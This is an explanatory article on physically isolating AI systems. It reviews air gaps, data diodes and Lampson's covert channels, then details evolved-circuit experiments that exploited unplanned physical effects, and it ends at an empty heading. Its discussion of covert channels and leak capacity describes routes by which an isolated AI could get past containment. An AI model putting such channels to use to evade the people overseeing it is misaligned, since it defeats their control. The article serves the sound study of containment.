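# Physical isolation of AI systems and the unintended hardware solutions found by automated search

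## Physical isolation, search-based design and the claim that links them

Physical isolation means keeping a computer from exchanging information with the outside by physical means. The machine has no network connection, its operators control its power supply, metal shielding surrounds it, and locks or guards limit who can approach it. Armed forces and industrial plants isolate some computers this way, and writers on AI safety have considered doing the same with AI systems whose behaviour nobody can yet vouch for.

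Writers on AI safety have cited experiments in electronics as a reason to doubt that anyone can list every physical channel open to an isolated AI system. In the 1990s and early 2000s, a few researchers used automated search to design electronic circuits and tested every candidate on real hardware. Some of the circuits worked through physical effects that nobody had planned. One told two audio tones apart without any of the timing components an engineer would have used, and several that were meant to oscillate picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead.

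### Isolation by software and by physical means

People usually run programs they don't trust in a sandbox. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several definitions, most of which describe a restricted environment where a program can reach only authorised resources. The program usually cannot access the file system or the network. A familiar example of a sandboxed program is the Java applet, a small program that a web page could run inside a browser.

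A sandbox does not change the hardware of the machine it runs on. That machine may have a network card, a disk and other running programs, and only software keeps the untrusted program from reaching them. A flaw in that software can give the program access. Physical isolation removes the equipment itself, so on a computer with no network hardware, a program that breaks every software rule still has no network to reach. Operators can use both methods.

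The best-known part of physical isolation is the air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and outside systems. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection. Data can still move between them, but only by hand and under human control. In his example, a person carries a disk across a room from one computer to the other.

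Even this short definition has needed revision. In October 2022, a network-security group of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on rules for web certificates, discussed how to define the term. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied to several wordings offered by Ben Wilson. One kept the standard definition and added "or wirelessly" to the phrase about physical connection. Another ruled out electrical and wireless connections and then "any other networking". The first adds one item to the list of excluded connections, while the second tries to cover everything else with a general phrase that does not tell an engineer what to measure.

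Information can cross a barrier in two directions, and engineers can control each separately. Outward flow would let an isolated AI system send data, or instructions to other machines, while inward flow would let it learn about its surroundings or receive messages. The NIST glossary describes a *one-way transfer device*, often called a data diode, as a mechanism, usually in hardware, that enforces flow in a single direction "with varying degrees of assurance". A typical design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with no return path. The circuits that picked up radio signals are a case of inward flow, and nobody reported that they sent anything.

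Containment means limiting what an AI system can affect or communicate with, whatever it tries to do. Physical isolation is narrower, because shielding does not stop a system from affecting the world through people who read its answers and act on them.

### Listing the channels

Computer scientists knew how hard it is to list every channel long before anyone applied the problem to AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who hands confidential data to a program, the "service", that somebody else owns. The customer wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to its owner. An operating system can deal with obvious routes such as files and messages, but Lampson also described less obvious ones. For instance, the owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in it. Restricting the form of bills cuts the leak to a few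 bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.

File locks, which were not designed to carry messages, give another route. Some systems prevent one program from writing a file while another is reading it. The service can hold a file open to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file, and an error means 1. Two more files act as clocks, one for the sender to show that a bit is ready and one for the receiver to show that it has arrived, so the service can send a steady stream of bits.

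The service can also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, and a program running at the same time can observe the effect on the machine's performance. Lampson called this a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". The signal is noisy, but he pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably however small the effect is, provided that it is not zero. The price is speed. Information theory puts a number on it, the channel capacity, which is the highest rate at which information can pass reliably. For a channel of bandwidth *B* with random (Gaussian) noise, the capacity in bits per second is

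*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose the bandwidth is 1,000 hertz and the signal is a thousand times weaker than the noise. The capacity is then about 1.4 bits per second, which is useless for moving a large file and ample for a password.

Lampson wrote that a supervisor program must guard against every possible leak if customers are to trust it. He called the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite", and said that someone has to list and block every one. But he doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

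Lampson noted that a program would be confined if it made no calls on any other program, but he judged this total isolation "quite impractical", since even the ordinary sharing of processor time and memory involves such calls. He preferred to let the customer fix in advance what goes into each channel, with the supervisor slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity to match. A less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the capacity of the covert channels. Both remedies still require somebody to know which channels exist, and Lampson treated his own examples as a complete set for the purposes of his argument.

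He was writing about programs that share one computer. Running the untrusted program on its own machine, with no connection to any other, removes the shared files, locks and load, but physical channels remain. A working computer gives off energy as radio waves, magnetic fields, sound, light and heat, and along its power line, and nearby equipment might pick up any of these. A metal enclosure weakens the radio waves. Engineers state its shielding effectiveness in decibels at a given frequency, and 60 decibels means that the field outside is a thousandth of its unshielded strength. The figure applies only at that frequency and does not cover sound or heat.

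### Search by evolution

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that repeatedly varies candidate designs, scores them and keeps the better ones. Gordon and Bentley describe the cycle in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field from University College London. The program scores each candidate in a population, then selects among them with some randomness, giving those with better scores a better chance. It recombines and mutates the selected candidates, returns the offspring to the population and repeats the cycle. In the genetic algorithm, the version researchers most often use for hardware, each candidate is a string of bits. Recombination swaps stretches of bits between two strings, and mutation flips single bits at random.

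The fitness function turns a candidate's measured behaviour into a score, and it is normally the only place where the designers express what they want. Gordon and Bentley recommend treating the circuit as a black box and judging it only by its behaviour, because this leaves the search free to find designs that a person would not. It also means that a circuit that gives the right output for a reason unrelated to its intended design scores as well as one that works as intended.

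The score also cannot cover all of a circuit's behaviour. A circuit with eighty input pins has 2⁸⁰ possible inputs, and checking them at a million a second would take longer than the age of the universe. The score is therefore based on a sample of the circuit's behaviour, under whatever conditions happened to hold during the test.

Evolving circuits requires hardware that can change quickly. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip with a grid of cells and configuration bits that set what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to. Writing a new string of bits into the chip's memory turns it into a different circuit, and a genetic algorithm can use that string directly as a candidate.

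Extrinsic evolution scores each candidate circuit by simulating its behavior. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* defines intrinsic evolution as evolution in which each fitness evaluation is a measurement of the circuit on a real reconfigurable chip. Hugo de Garis proposed both terms when most researchers had to simulate because building each candidate took too long. Wear was another reason to simulate. A programmable chip that a Japanese laboratory used in its early experiments failed after roughly ten thousand rewrites, so the laboratory scored its candidates in a logic simulator.

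Whether a search tests circuits in a simulator or on physical hardware decides which physical effects it can find. Bird and Layzell, who reported the radio-receiving circuits in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, argue that a simulation limits in advance how a device can interact with its surroundings. The experimenter has to specify how each stimulus affects the device, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. A circuit cannot become a radio in a simulator without radio waves, but on a laboratory bench the waves are already there. Gordon and Bentley point out, however, that a simulator could represent any kind of circuit given enough time and care, so the difference is practical. It is still a large difference, because experimenters can only simulate effects they have thought of.

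Unconstrained evolution, which is distinct from intrinsic evolution, works without the usual design rules, such as a clock that keeps all parts in step or a ban on free-running feedback loops. Thompson first tried it in simulation, where he evolved a network of fast logic gates into a slow oscillator. That search ignored the design rules, but it could use only the gate behaviour that the simulator modelled. The Japanese laboratory, by contrast, forbade feedback so that its circuits would behave on the chip as they had in the simulator. The circuits that writers on AI safety cite came from evolution that was both intrinsic and unconstrained.

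### What a logic gate is made of

Those design rules matter because digital circuits are physically analogue. A logic gate is an amplifier with very high gain, so a small change at its input drives its output almost immediately to fully high or fully low, which engineers call 1 and 0. While switching, the output passes through intermediate voltages and may show brief spurious pulses.

Designers avoid this messy interval by using synchronous circuits, in which a clock ticks slowly enough for every gate to settle before anything reads its output. The manufacturer guarantees that the gates will settle in time over a stated range of temperatures and supply voltages. If the designer follows the rules, the circuit on the chip will match the circuit on paper, and so will a copy on another chip of the same type. Gordon and Bentley call this simplification an abstraction, and note that digital circuits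 tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. An unconstrained search does not have to accept this drawback, because it can use the intermediate voltages and the delays as working parts.

Automated search can also use parasitic effects, which are physical properties of a circuit that its intended design does not use. For example, any two conductors that run side by side store a little charge between them, so they form an unintended capacitor. The programmable switches on the board that produced the radio circuits act mainly as small resistors, but Bird and Layzell point out that they also have some capacitance and inductance, so they may play an active part in an evolving circuit.

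Such effects are small but not always negligible. A capacitor discharges through a resistor with a time constant of *RC*, the resistance times the capacitance. A stray capacitance of 10 picofarads discharging through 10 megohms has a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, which is very long compared with the nanoseconds a gate takes to switch. A circuit with such a path could use it as a timer.

A circuit designed by automated search sometimes comes to rely on an influence between its parts, or between itself and its surroundings, that the designer did not plan. This unintended coupling matters for isolation because a circuit that relies on something outside itself is receiving information from outside.

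### The claim

Engineers build a barrier against the channels they have listed, but automated search has found solutions that rely on physical effects its designers had not listed. This makes it hard to prove that a barrier is complete.

The circuits support the claim's point about search, since they show that a blind procedure with a simple score can find effects its designers did not plan for. The claim's point about barriers largely applies to physics what Lampson wrote about software, but his point does not automatically carry over. A thick metal wall weakens every radio signal in its rated band, including those from sources nobody thought of, so engineers can sometimes block a whole class of channels without identifying each one. However, they cannot easily show that their list of classes is complete.

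The claim is about proof, which is normally absent in security, even for the systems that banks and armies rely on. Shirey quotes a NIST publication on assurance levels, which rate how confident one may be that a system meets its requirements. According to the publication, a rating is only a degree of confidence because it is often "virtually impossible" to know exactly how secure a system is.

A barrier that nobody can prove complete may still keep an AI system physically isolated for as long as necessary. Information can get out only if there is an unlisted channel with enough capacity to matter, something outside can receive the signal, and the system inside finds the channel and learns to use it. The search that produced the evolved circuits found such channels because the experimenters scored successive candidates on the physical hardware and fed the scores back into the search. An isolated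 AI system may have no such feedback about how its hardware affects the outside world.

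## The evolved tone discriminator and what its analysis found

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved the circuit that told two audio tones apart. Its input was a square wave (a voltage that switches between low and high) at either 1 or 10 kilohertz (kHz). He wanted the output to hold steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit like this could decode data sent over a telephone line as changes in frequency, but Thompson meant the task as a first step towards recognising patterns in signals.

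The task is trivial with a clock or with components outside the chip. An engineer could count the clock ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, and would find ten times as many for the 1 kHz tone as for the 10 kHz tone. An external resistor and capacitor could also time or filter the wave. Thompson supplied no clock and no external components. The search had only 100 logic cells, each of which passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds. A signal that went through all of them in turn would come out within half a microsecond, while one cycle lasts about 100 microseconds for the faster tone and about 1,000 for the slower one.

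A loop of cells can keep time for longer than a chain because a signal can go round it repeatedly. Engineers call the simplest clock of this kind a ring oscillator. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), a magazine article about the experiment, reports that Thompson thought a ring oscillator was unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than 100 cells. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

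### The chip and the search

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Thompson had a test version that was not yet on sale. He used a 10 by 10 corner, set all the remaining cells to a constant output, and fixed the positions of the single input and single output before he started.

Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Its central function unit can compute any logic function of two inputs or use one input to choose between two others. Each of the cell's four outputs carries either the function unit's result or a signal from one of the other three sides. A cell can therefore pass a neighbour's signal straight across while its function unit computes something unrelated.

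Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, which set the source of every output and the operation each function unit performed. The program could load any string without checking it first, because no string could damage the chip. The chip's internal connections run in one direction only, and two outputs can never be connected to each other.

The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. In each generation, it first copied the best string unchanged so that it could not be lost by chance. It then produced 49 more from parents selected by rank, with the best string having on average twice as many offspring as the median string. It recombined two parents with a probability of 0.7, cutting both at a single point, and then mutated an average of 2.7 bits in each new string, or about one bit in 670.

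Testing a candidate took five seconds. The equipment reset the chip to clear the previous circuit, then loaded the new string. A tone generator played ten half-second tones without gaps, five at each frequency, in a random order that changed with every test. During each tone, an analogue integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output. Its reading at the end of the tone was in effect the average output voltage.

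If *i*ₜ is the reading for tone number *t*, the score that Thompson used was

fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ Σ₁ *i*ₜ − *k*₂ Σ₁₀ *i*ₜ |,

where Σ₁ adds up the readings for the five 1 kHz tones, Σ₁₀ does the same for the five 10 kHz tones, and the two constants are *k*₁ = 1/30730.746 and *k*₂ = 1/30527.973. The score is highest when the average output for one tone is as far as possible from the average for the other. The vertical bars remove the sign, so it makes no difference which tone gives the high output.

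The constants correct for a flaw in the measuring equipment. A circuit that connects its input directly to its output should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the integrator's readings for such a circuit differed slightly between the two frequencies, by about 0.7 per cent, judging from the constants. With both constants set to 1, plain connections scored points for this difference, and the search got stuck on them because no small change improved the score. Thompson adjusted the constants by experiment until a plain connection scored zero. The search had therefore exploited an unplanned physical effect in the test equipment before it produced anything unusual on the chip.

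In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates logic 0 from logic 1. Scoring by average voltage instead rewarded very small improvements, so the algorithm could select better circuits long before any came close to doing the task.

### From a constant output to a working circuit

None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task. The best one put out 5 volts whatever the input, and measurement noise raised its score slightly above zero.

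By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input to its output. During the high half of each cycle, the output also made small oscillations just below the normal high voltage. These were faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the circuit was already producing voltages that digital logic does not use. A hundred generations later, the output also occasionally dropped briefly to 0 volts when it would otherwise have been high.

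At generation 650, the best circuit's output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, apart from occasional low pulses and a trace of the input wave, but the circuit still copied the 10 kHz tone to its output. By generation 1100, the output for the 1 kHz tone was almost perfectly steady. A circuit like this is about halfway to the best possible score, since its output averages 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone and roughly 2.5 volts for the 10 kHz tone.

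By generation 1400, the output for the 1 kHz tone was no longer neat. The output was mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, which gave a larger difference between the averages, but the waveforms were irregular. They improved gradually over the next thousand generations without looking any more like digital signals. Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

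By generation 2800 the only remaining fault was rapid glitching during the 10 kHz tone. The outputs had also swapped, to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, but the score did not depend on which tone gave the high output. At generation 3500 the output looked perfect in a photograph of the oscilloscope screen but still had occasional spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4100. Thompson ran the algorithm for about another thousand generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, with no visible delay, when the input switched from one tone to the other.

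### How many physical tests it took

The search tested 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, for a total of 250,000 tests on the physical chip. At five seconds each, that many tests take about 14.5 days, which agrees with Thompson's figure of two to three weeks for the whole experiment. The last visible improvement came after about 205,000 tests, or roughly twelve days. Thompson worked on another project while the search ran.

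The time spent playing the tones determined this pace, since loading a circuit and breeding a new generation took almost no time by comparison. If each test had lasted a hundredth of a second, as it might for a task with faster signals, 250,000 tests would have taken about 42 minutes. Thompson did not know whether shorter tests would have worked for the tones. A test has to be accurate enough to distinguish a small improvement from noise.

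There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,800 bits, or about 10⁵⁴², so the search tried only a minute fraction of them, and it concentrated on similar ones. Two random strings of this length differ in about 900 places, but Thompson found that the population had converged on a set of closely related strings before the scores began to rise. From then on, the algorithm made small changes to one family of circuits and favoured the changes that helped.

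Many of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ strings also describe the same circuit on paper. For example, some bits select which neighbour supplies an input that the cell's function ignores, so changing them doesn't change the logic diagram. But a later study of this circuit's ancestors found that such bits can affect how the physical chip behaves.

Each test gave the algorithm a single number. Those 250,000 numbers were all the information it ever received about the physics of the chip.

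### The 32 cells

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the final circuit contributed to its behaviour. He first traced every path of wires and function units that led to the output, and removed everything not on these paths. He kept connections even where a function unit should in theory have ignored them, because nobody knew exactly how these units behave inside free-running loops. About half of the circuit remained, and it contained many feedback paths.

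A cell can have a path to the output without contributing anything, so he next tested cells by clamping them, which means forcing a cell's function unit to output a constant 0 or 1. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it at a random value and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another cell, until it had found the largest set of cells it could clamp together without lowering the score.

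These tests were longer than those in the original search so that they would reveal small losses in performance, but they still missed some. Several cells in the top left corner each had so little influence that the program could clamp them one after another without detecting any change, until the combined effect was quite noticeable. Thompson checked these cases by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch rare spikes in the output.

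Thompson was left with 32 cells. A few of them, which he shaded grey in his drawing, had no path to the output. He had already removed these from the traced diagram for that reason, but the circuit worked less well when he clamped them.

Clamping most of the grey cells had only a small effect. Clamping one in the top left corner caused unwanted pulses in the output, or a short delay before the output changed when the tone changed. But when Thompson clamped the function unit of a grey cell at the bottom right, the circuit's performance fell severely, even though none of the cell's neighbours used that unit's output. Two signals belonging to the rest of the circuit passed straight across this cell.

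The influence did not travel along the normal wires between cells, so Thompson suggested that it acted very locally on neighbouring components, through either the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. *Evolving A Conscious Machine* (Taubes, 1998), a magazine article that draws on conversations with Thompson, adds a third possibility, interaction through the silicon underneath the circuit, but describes electromagnetic coupling as the most likely. Chip designers know about electromagnetic coupling and lay out their circuits to keep it from affecting performance.

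Popular accounts often give the wrong number of cells. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), for instance, gives 37. The figure probably goes back to Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output but were still necessary, which adds up to 37. But Thompson's 32 already includes the grey cells. Taubes reports that the other 68 cells could all be held constant without affecting performance, which would be impossible if five of them were necessary. If Davidson was right that there were five grey cells, only 27 of the 32 had a path to the output.

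Damn Interesting also writes that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five cells. His own paper reports an effect that severe for only one cell.

Claims about the circuit's efficiency also need care, because nobody reports building a conventional circuit on the same chip for comparison. Thompson told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or at least a clock. In his own paper, he claimed only that the evolved circuit takes up much less silicon than a human design would, and he conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

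### A circuit that is static while it measures

For some time nobody could say how the circuit worked. Thompson told Davidson that he did not have "the faintest idea". He believed the feedback loops made delayed and altered copies of the signal, which interfered with the original in a way that separated the tones.

In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell warned that an evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate jobs, as human designs usually do, so an analyst may have to settle for answering narrower questions. They first treated every cell of the tone discriminator as if it were an ordinary logic gate and drew the circuit as a logic diagram. It had three parts, which they called A, B and C, and several free-running loops.

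Many gates in the diagram have an input that can override the others. An AND gate with one input at 0, for example, outputs 0 regardless of its other input. Whenever the circuit's input is high, these gates break every loop in parts A and B, one after another. All the gates in both parts settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input goes low. Part C, which supplies the circuit's output, then feeds that output back to itself and normally holds its last value, like a one-bit memory.

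Thompson and Layzell also found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low, and that a single high pulse is enough to change it. A short pulse, like those in the 10 kHz tone, sets the output high, and a long one, like those in the 1 kHz tone, sets it low. The output reaches its new value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the low interval between pulses has no effect.

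The long pulse lasts about 500 microseconds and the short one about 50. (The article's web edition gives these figures in milliseconds, which must be a misprint, since one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts only a millisecond.) The gates stop changing within the first 20 nanoseconds of a pulse that may last 25,000 times as long, yet the output after the pulse depends on the pulse's length. The loops could not be comparing delayed copies of the signal during the rest of the pulse, because their gates had stopped changing.

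Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change, fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. The extra connection sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity during the pulse.

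Pulses too brief to show up at an outside pin might still have been circulating in the loops. To test for them, the researchers built a detector from two cells on the chip. It should have caught any pulse strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds, but it caught none.

### What could hold the length of the pulse

Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit with many time delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real one did, but it never distinguished the tones. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate chips, copying the way the FPGA implements its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version did not work either. Both copies had the right logic and roughly the right timing, so the original must have depended on some physical property of the FPGA that neither copy reproduced.

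The researchers also examined the first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them changed such things as the source of an input that a cell did not use. The ability to separate the tones therefore began with changes that did not appear in the logic diagram.

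Similar oscillations appear inside part A of the final circuit. When the input goes low and releases part A from its fixed state, the first 100 nanoseconds of its oscillation depend on the length of the pulse that just ended. Parts B and C turn this brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well and could reproduce it in simulation, but they could not explain how part A started in a different condition after a long pulse than after a short one.

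They ruled out circulating pulses and other circuit activity, metastability (in which a gate hovers for a while between 0 and 1), and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. Their remaining guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

If the time constant were 100 microseconds, such a capacitance would hold about 61 per cent of its charge after a 50-microsecond pulse and less than 1 per cent after a 500-microsecond pulse. Part A would then start from a clearly different voltage in each case. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a capacitor in the circuit.

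Thompson's earlier measurements are consistent with a timer on roughly this scale. At its normal temperature, the circuit gave a steady high output for frequencies above 4.5 kHz, a steady low output below 1.6 kHz, and a mixture of the two in between. These limits correspond to pulse lengths of about 110 and 310 microseconds. They moved when he warmed or cooled the chip, as they would if the timing came from the physical properties of its components. But many other slow physical effects also vary with temperature, so the shift does not show that capacitance was responsible.

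No later publication appears to have identified the effect. Xilinx discontinued this family of chips soon after the experiments, which made further work on the circuit harder.

The analysis partly explained the grey cells. Each lies on or beside the route of the signals from part A to parts B and C, and the delays on those routes are critical. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in their simulation, the output went wrong in much the same way as when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore fine-tune the delays but are not the source of the timing. The experiments did not establish how a cell could change the delay on a wire it was not connected to.

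### Assurance without a full explanation

Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit because one with free-running loops can work well for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, even if nothing around it has changed. A search that tests each circuit for five seconds cannot detect a fault that appears once a week, so a circuit with such a fault could pass.

They concluded that this was very unlikely here. Every time the input goes high, the logic returns to the same kind of fixed, predictable state. With the slower tone, this happens a thousand times a second, so an irregularity in the loops cannot build up over hours or days. They could conclude this without knowing what the timing mechanism was.

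The argument is incomplete because whatever records the length of the pulse is not part of the logic that settles. Another observation partly addresses this. The circuit can recognise a pulse with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, which suggests that whatever records the length also resets almost at once. Their assurance covers only faults that arise from the circuit's own dynamics. They treated ageing, temperature and a change of chip as a separate problem.

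The case is relevant to physical isolation because it offers evidence on how well people can find an unplanned physical effect that a search has used. Thompson and Layzell had the complete configuration, the chip itself and a record of the circuit's ancestors. They located the effect in one part of the circuit and limited what it could do, but could not identify it. Most analysts of an isolated computer would have to examine a far larger system. However, a barrier can block some effects even if nobody has identified them.

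Nothing in the analysis suggests that the tone discriminator relied on signals from outside the chip, apart from its input. Some of Thompson's other circuits may have. Taubes reports that they responded in some way to the activity of the personal computer running the genetic algorithm, and that one failed during a public demonstration after Thompson slightly changed the program. Taubes gives no measurements and does not explain how the computer's activity reached the circuits. In the tone experiment, the chip sat on a card plugged into the computer. If the other circuits used the same arrangement, the shared wiring and power supply would be an obvious route.

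## The circuit that became a radio receiver

The circuits that picked up radio signals are a better-documented case of hardware responding to nearby computers. They came from experiments in which Layzell, Thompson's colleague, tried to evolve oscillators, which are circuits that generate a regularly repeating signal. Layzell and Jon Bird, another Sussex researcher, published the results in the proceedings of a May 2002 conference in Honolulu.

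### A board for evolving transistor circuits

Layzell evolved circuits from transistors, which are simpler than the logic gates of an FPGA. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) explains that he built his own hardware because an FPGA confines the search to the components and wiring its manufacturer chose, and nobody can attach a probe to the wires inside it.

His board holds up to six small plug-in boards, which carry the components for an experiment. Each small board has eight lines to the main board, where a triangular grid of electronic switches can connect any of the 48 lines to any other. The grid has about 1,500 switches, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. A computer can set all of them in less than a millisecond.

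Unlike Thompson's FPGA, this board could destroy itself. A switch burns out if it carries more than about 25 milliamps, and many settings connect the two sides of the power supply directly. Layzell considered checking for these settings in software, but there were so many that he expected to miss some. Instead, he limited the supply to 2.5 volts. Any short circuit on the board passes through at least two switches, each with a resistance of at least 50 ohms, so by Ohm's law the current through it cannot exceed 25 milliamps.

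### A logic gate that needed an oscilloscope

Layzell's first task for the board was a NOT gate, which turns a high input into a low output and a low input into a high output. He gave the search two transistors and a 2.8-volt supply, slightly above his own safe limit. Each test applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order. The score measured how much higher the output was for the low inputs than for the high ones. A perfect gate would have scored 140,000, and a circuit with a constant output would have scored about zero.

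For roughly 2,000 generations nothing worked, because the early circuits had so many closed switches that they short-circuited the transistors. Then a circuit appeared that consistently scored just above zero. Within about 50 more generations the search had raised the score to around 133,000, and the circuit behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope.

According to its circuit diagram, the gate should not have worked, because current needs a complete path and the gate had no connection to the 0-volt side of the power supply. Layzell found that the path ran through the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output. The oscilloscope's input resistance is 10 megohms, so at 2.8 volts it passes at most 0.28 microamps, but this was enough. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. As a second check, Bird and Layzell report a simulation in which the circuit also worked with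 a plain resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

The gate scored almost the same when Layzell plugged in different transistors, but it depended on the oscilloscope, which was test equipment that nobody regarded as part of the circuit. A later NOT gate, which he evolved with ten transistors available, worked without the oscilloscope.

### An oscillator without capacitors

Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, and low frequencies tend to need large capacitors. These are hard to make on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them outside it, which adds cost. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator with a precise frequency of 25 kHz from ten transistors and no capacitors. The tone discriminator suggested that a search could find the necessary timing in stray physical properties.

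*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, describes an earlier project in which FPGA circuits scored well because of aliasing, an error that occurs when measuring equipment samples a signal too infrequently to follow it. For example, equipment that takes 100,000 readings a second cannot distinguish a 75 kHz wave from a 25 kHz one. The circuits oscillated at a multiple of the target frequency, which the equipment recorded as the target.

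Layzell avoided aliasing by placing a frequency-to-voltage converter between the board and the computer that recorded the results. The converter turned the frequency of any signal it received into a steady voltage, but it could not show whether the circuit had generated that signal.

Scoring the circuits on oscillation alone did not work. A loop of logic gates will probably oscillate without special arrangement, but a network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages and currents are set precisely. Layzell confirmed that random circuits almost never meet this condition in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation. When every candidate fails, the search has no basis for selecting one over another.

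He therefore rewarded output with a higher amplitude, even when it was only noise. This favoured circuits that amplified, a sensible first step because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back to its input. However, a circuit that amplifies noise can also amplify any other weak signal that reaches it.

### The score

After the computer had set the switches, it waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle. It then took 20 readings, one every 100 microseconds, over 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. The whole test took less than 8 milliseconds, while Thompson had tested each of his circuits for five seconds.

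The converter responded to signals with an amplitude above 10 millivolts. Its output ranged from 0 to 6 volts in proportion to the frequency, and Layzell adjusted it to give 3 volts at 25 kHz. The score was

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*f*ₜ − |*f*ₜ − *f*|) if *f* is above 60 Hz,

fitness = *a* if *f* is 60 Hz or below.

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *f*ₜ is the target, 25 kHz. *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, so their ratio is 1 for a steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more. The last bracket is largest at the target and falls to zero at 0 and 50 kHz. The constant *k* converts frequency to voltage.

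Layzell included the 60 Hz limit to exclude one signal from the surroundings, the hum that wiring picks up from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. Without the limit, a circuit could have earned points for the frequency of the hum.

The following scores are for invented signals. Bird and Layzell do not state the unit of *a*. The table uses volts as an assumption, which makes *k* 3 volts per 25 kHz, or 0.12 volts per kHz.

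| Illustrative output | Amplitude | Average frequency | *f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains hum | 30 mV | 50 Hz | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Amplified noise | 30 mV | 10 kHz | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Received radio signal | 30 mV | 24 kHz | 0.9 | 2.62 |
| True oscillator | 100 mV | 25 kHz | 1.0 | 3.10 |

For the received signal, the frequency term is 0.12 × 24 × 0.9, or about 2.59, and the amplitude adds 0.03. The total is about 85 per cent of the true oscillator's score and almost ten times the score for noise. Amplitude is mainly useful at the start of the search, when it can guide circuits towards the 10 millivolts that the converter needs, and it matters little once there is a frequency to measure.

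### The results

Layzell ran the search 20 times. Ten runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1 per cent of 25 kHz and an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe them as the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies.

Nobody could say exactly how these circuits worked. Measurements on a typical circuit ruled out beat frequencies, in which two fast oscillations combine into a slower one. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected in the real circuit did not oscillate. The frequency changed when he swapped the transistors for others of the same type. He suspected that the programmable switches were important. He had designed the board to let him measure any point in a circuit, but he could reach only the two ends of each switch, not the circuitry around it inside the chip.

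Some other circuits also scored highly, but on the oscilloscope they did not oscillate steadily. Their outputs had an amplitude of only 10 to 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits had amplified radio signals from nearby personal computers, which stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well. They do not say how many circuits did this.

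The paper states its conclusion cautiously ("It seems that"). It does not identify which part of a computer produced the signals, and it reports no test with the computers switched off or the board shielded. Its evidence concerns how the circuits could have received a signal.

### The aerial and the open switch

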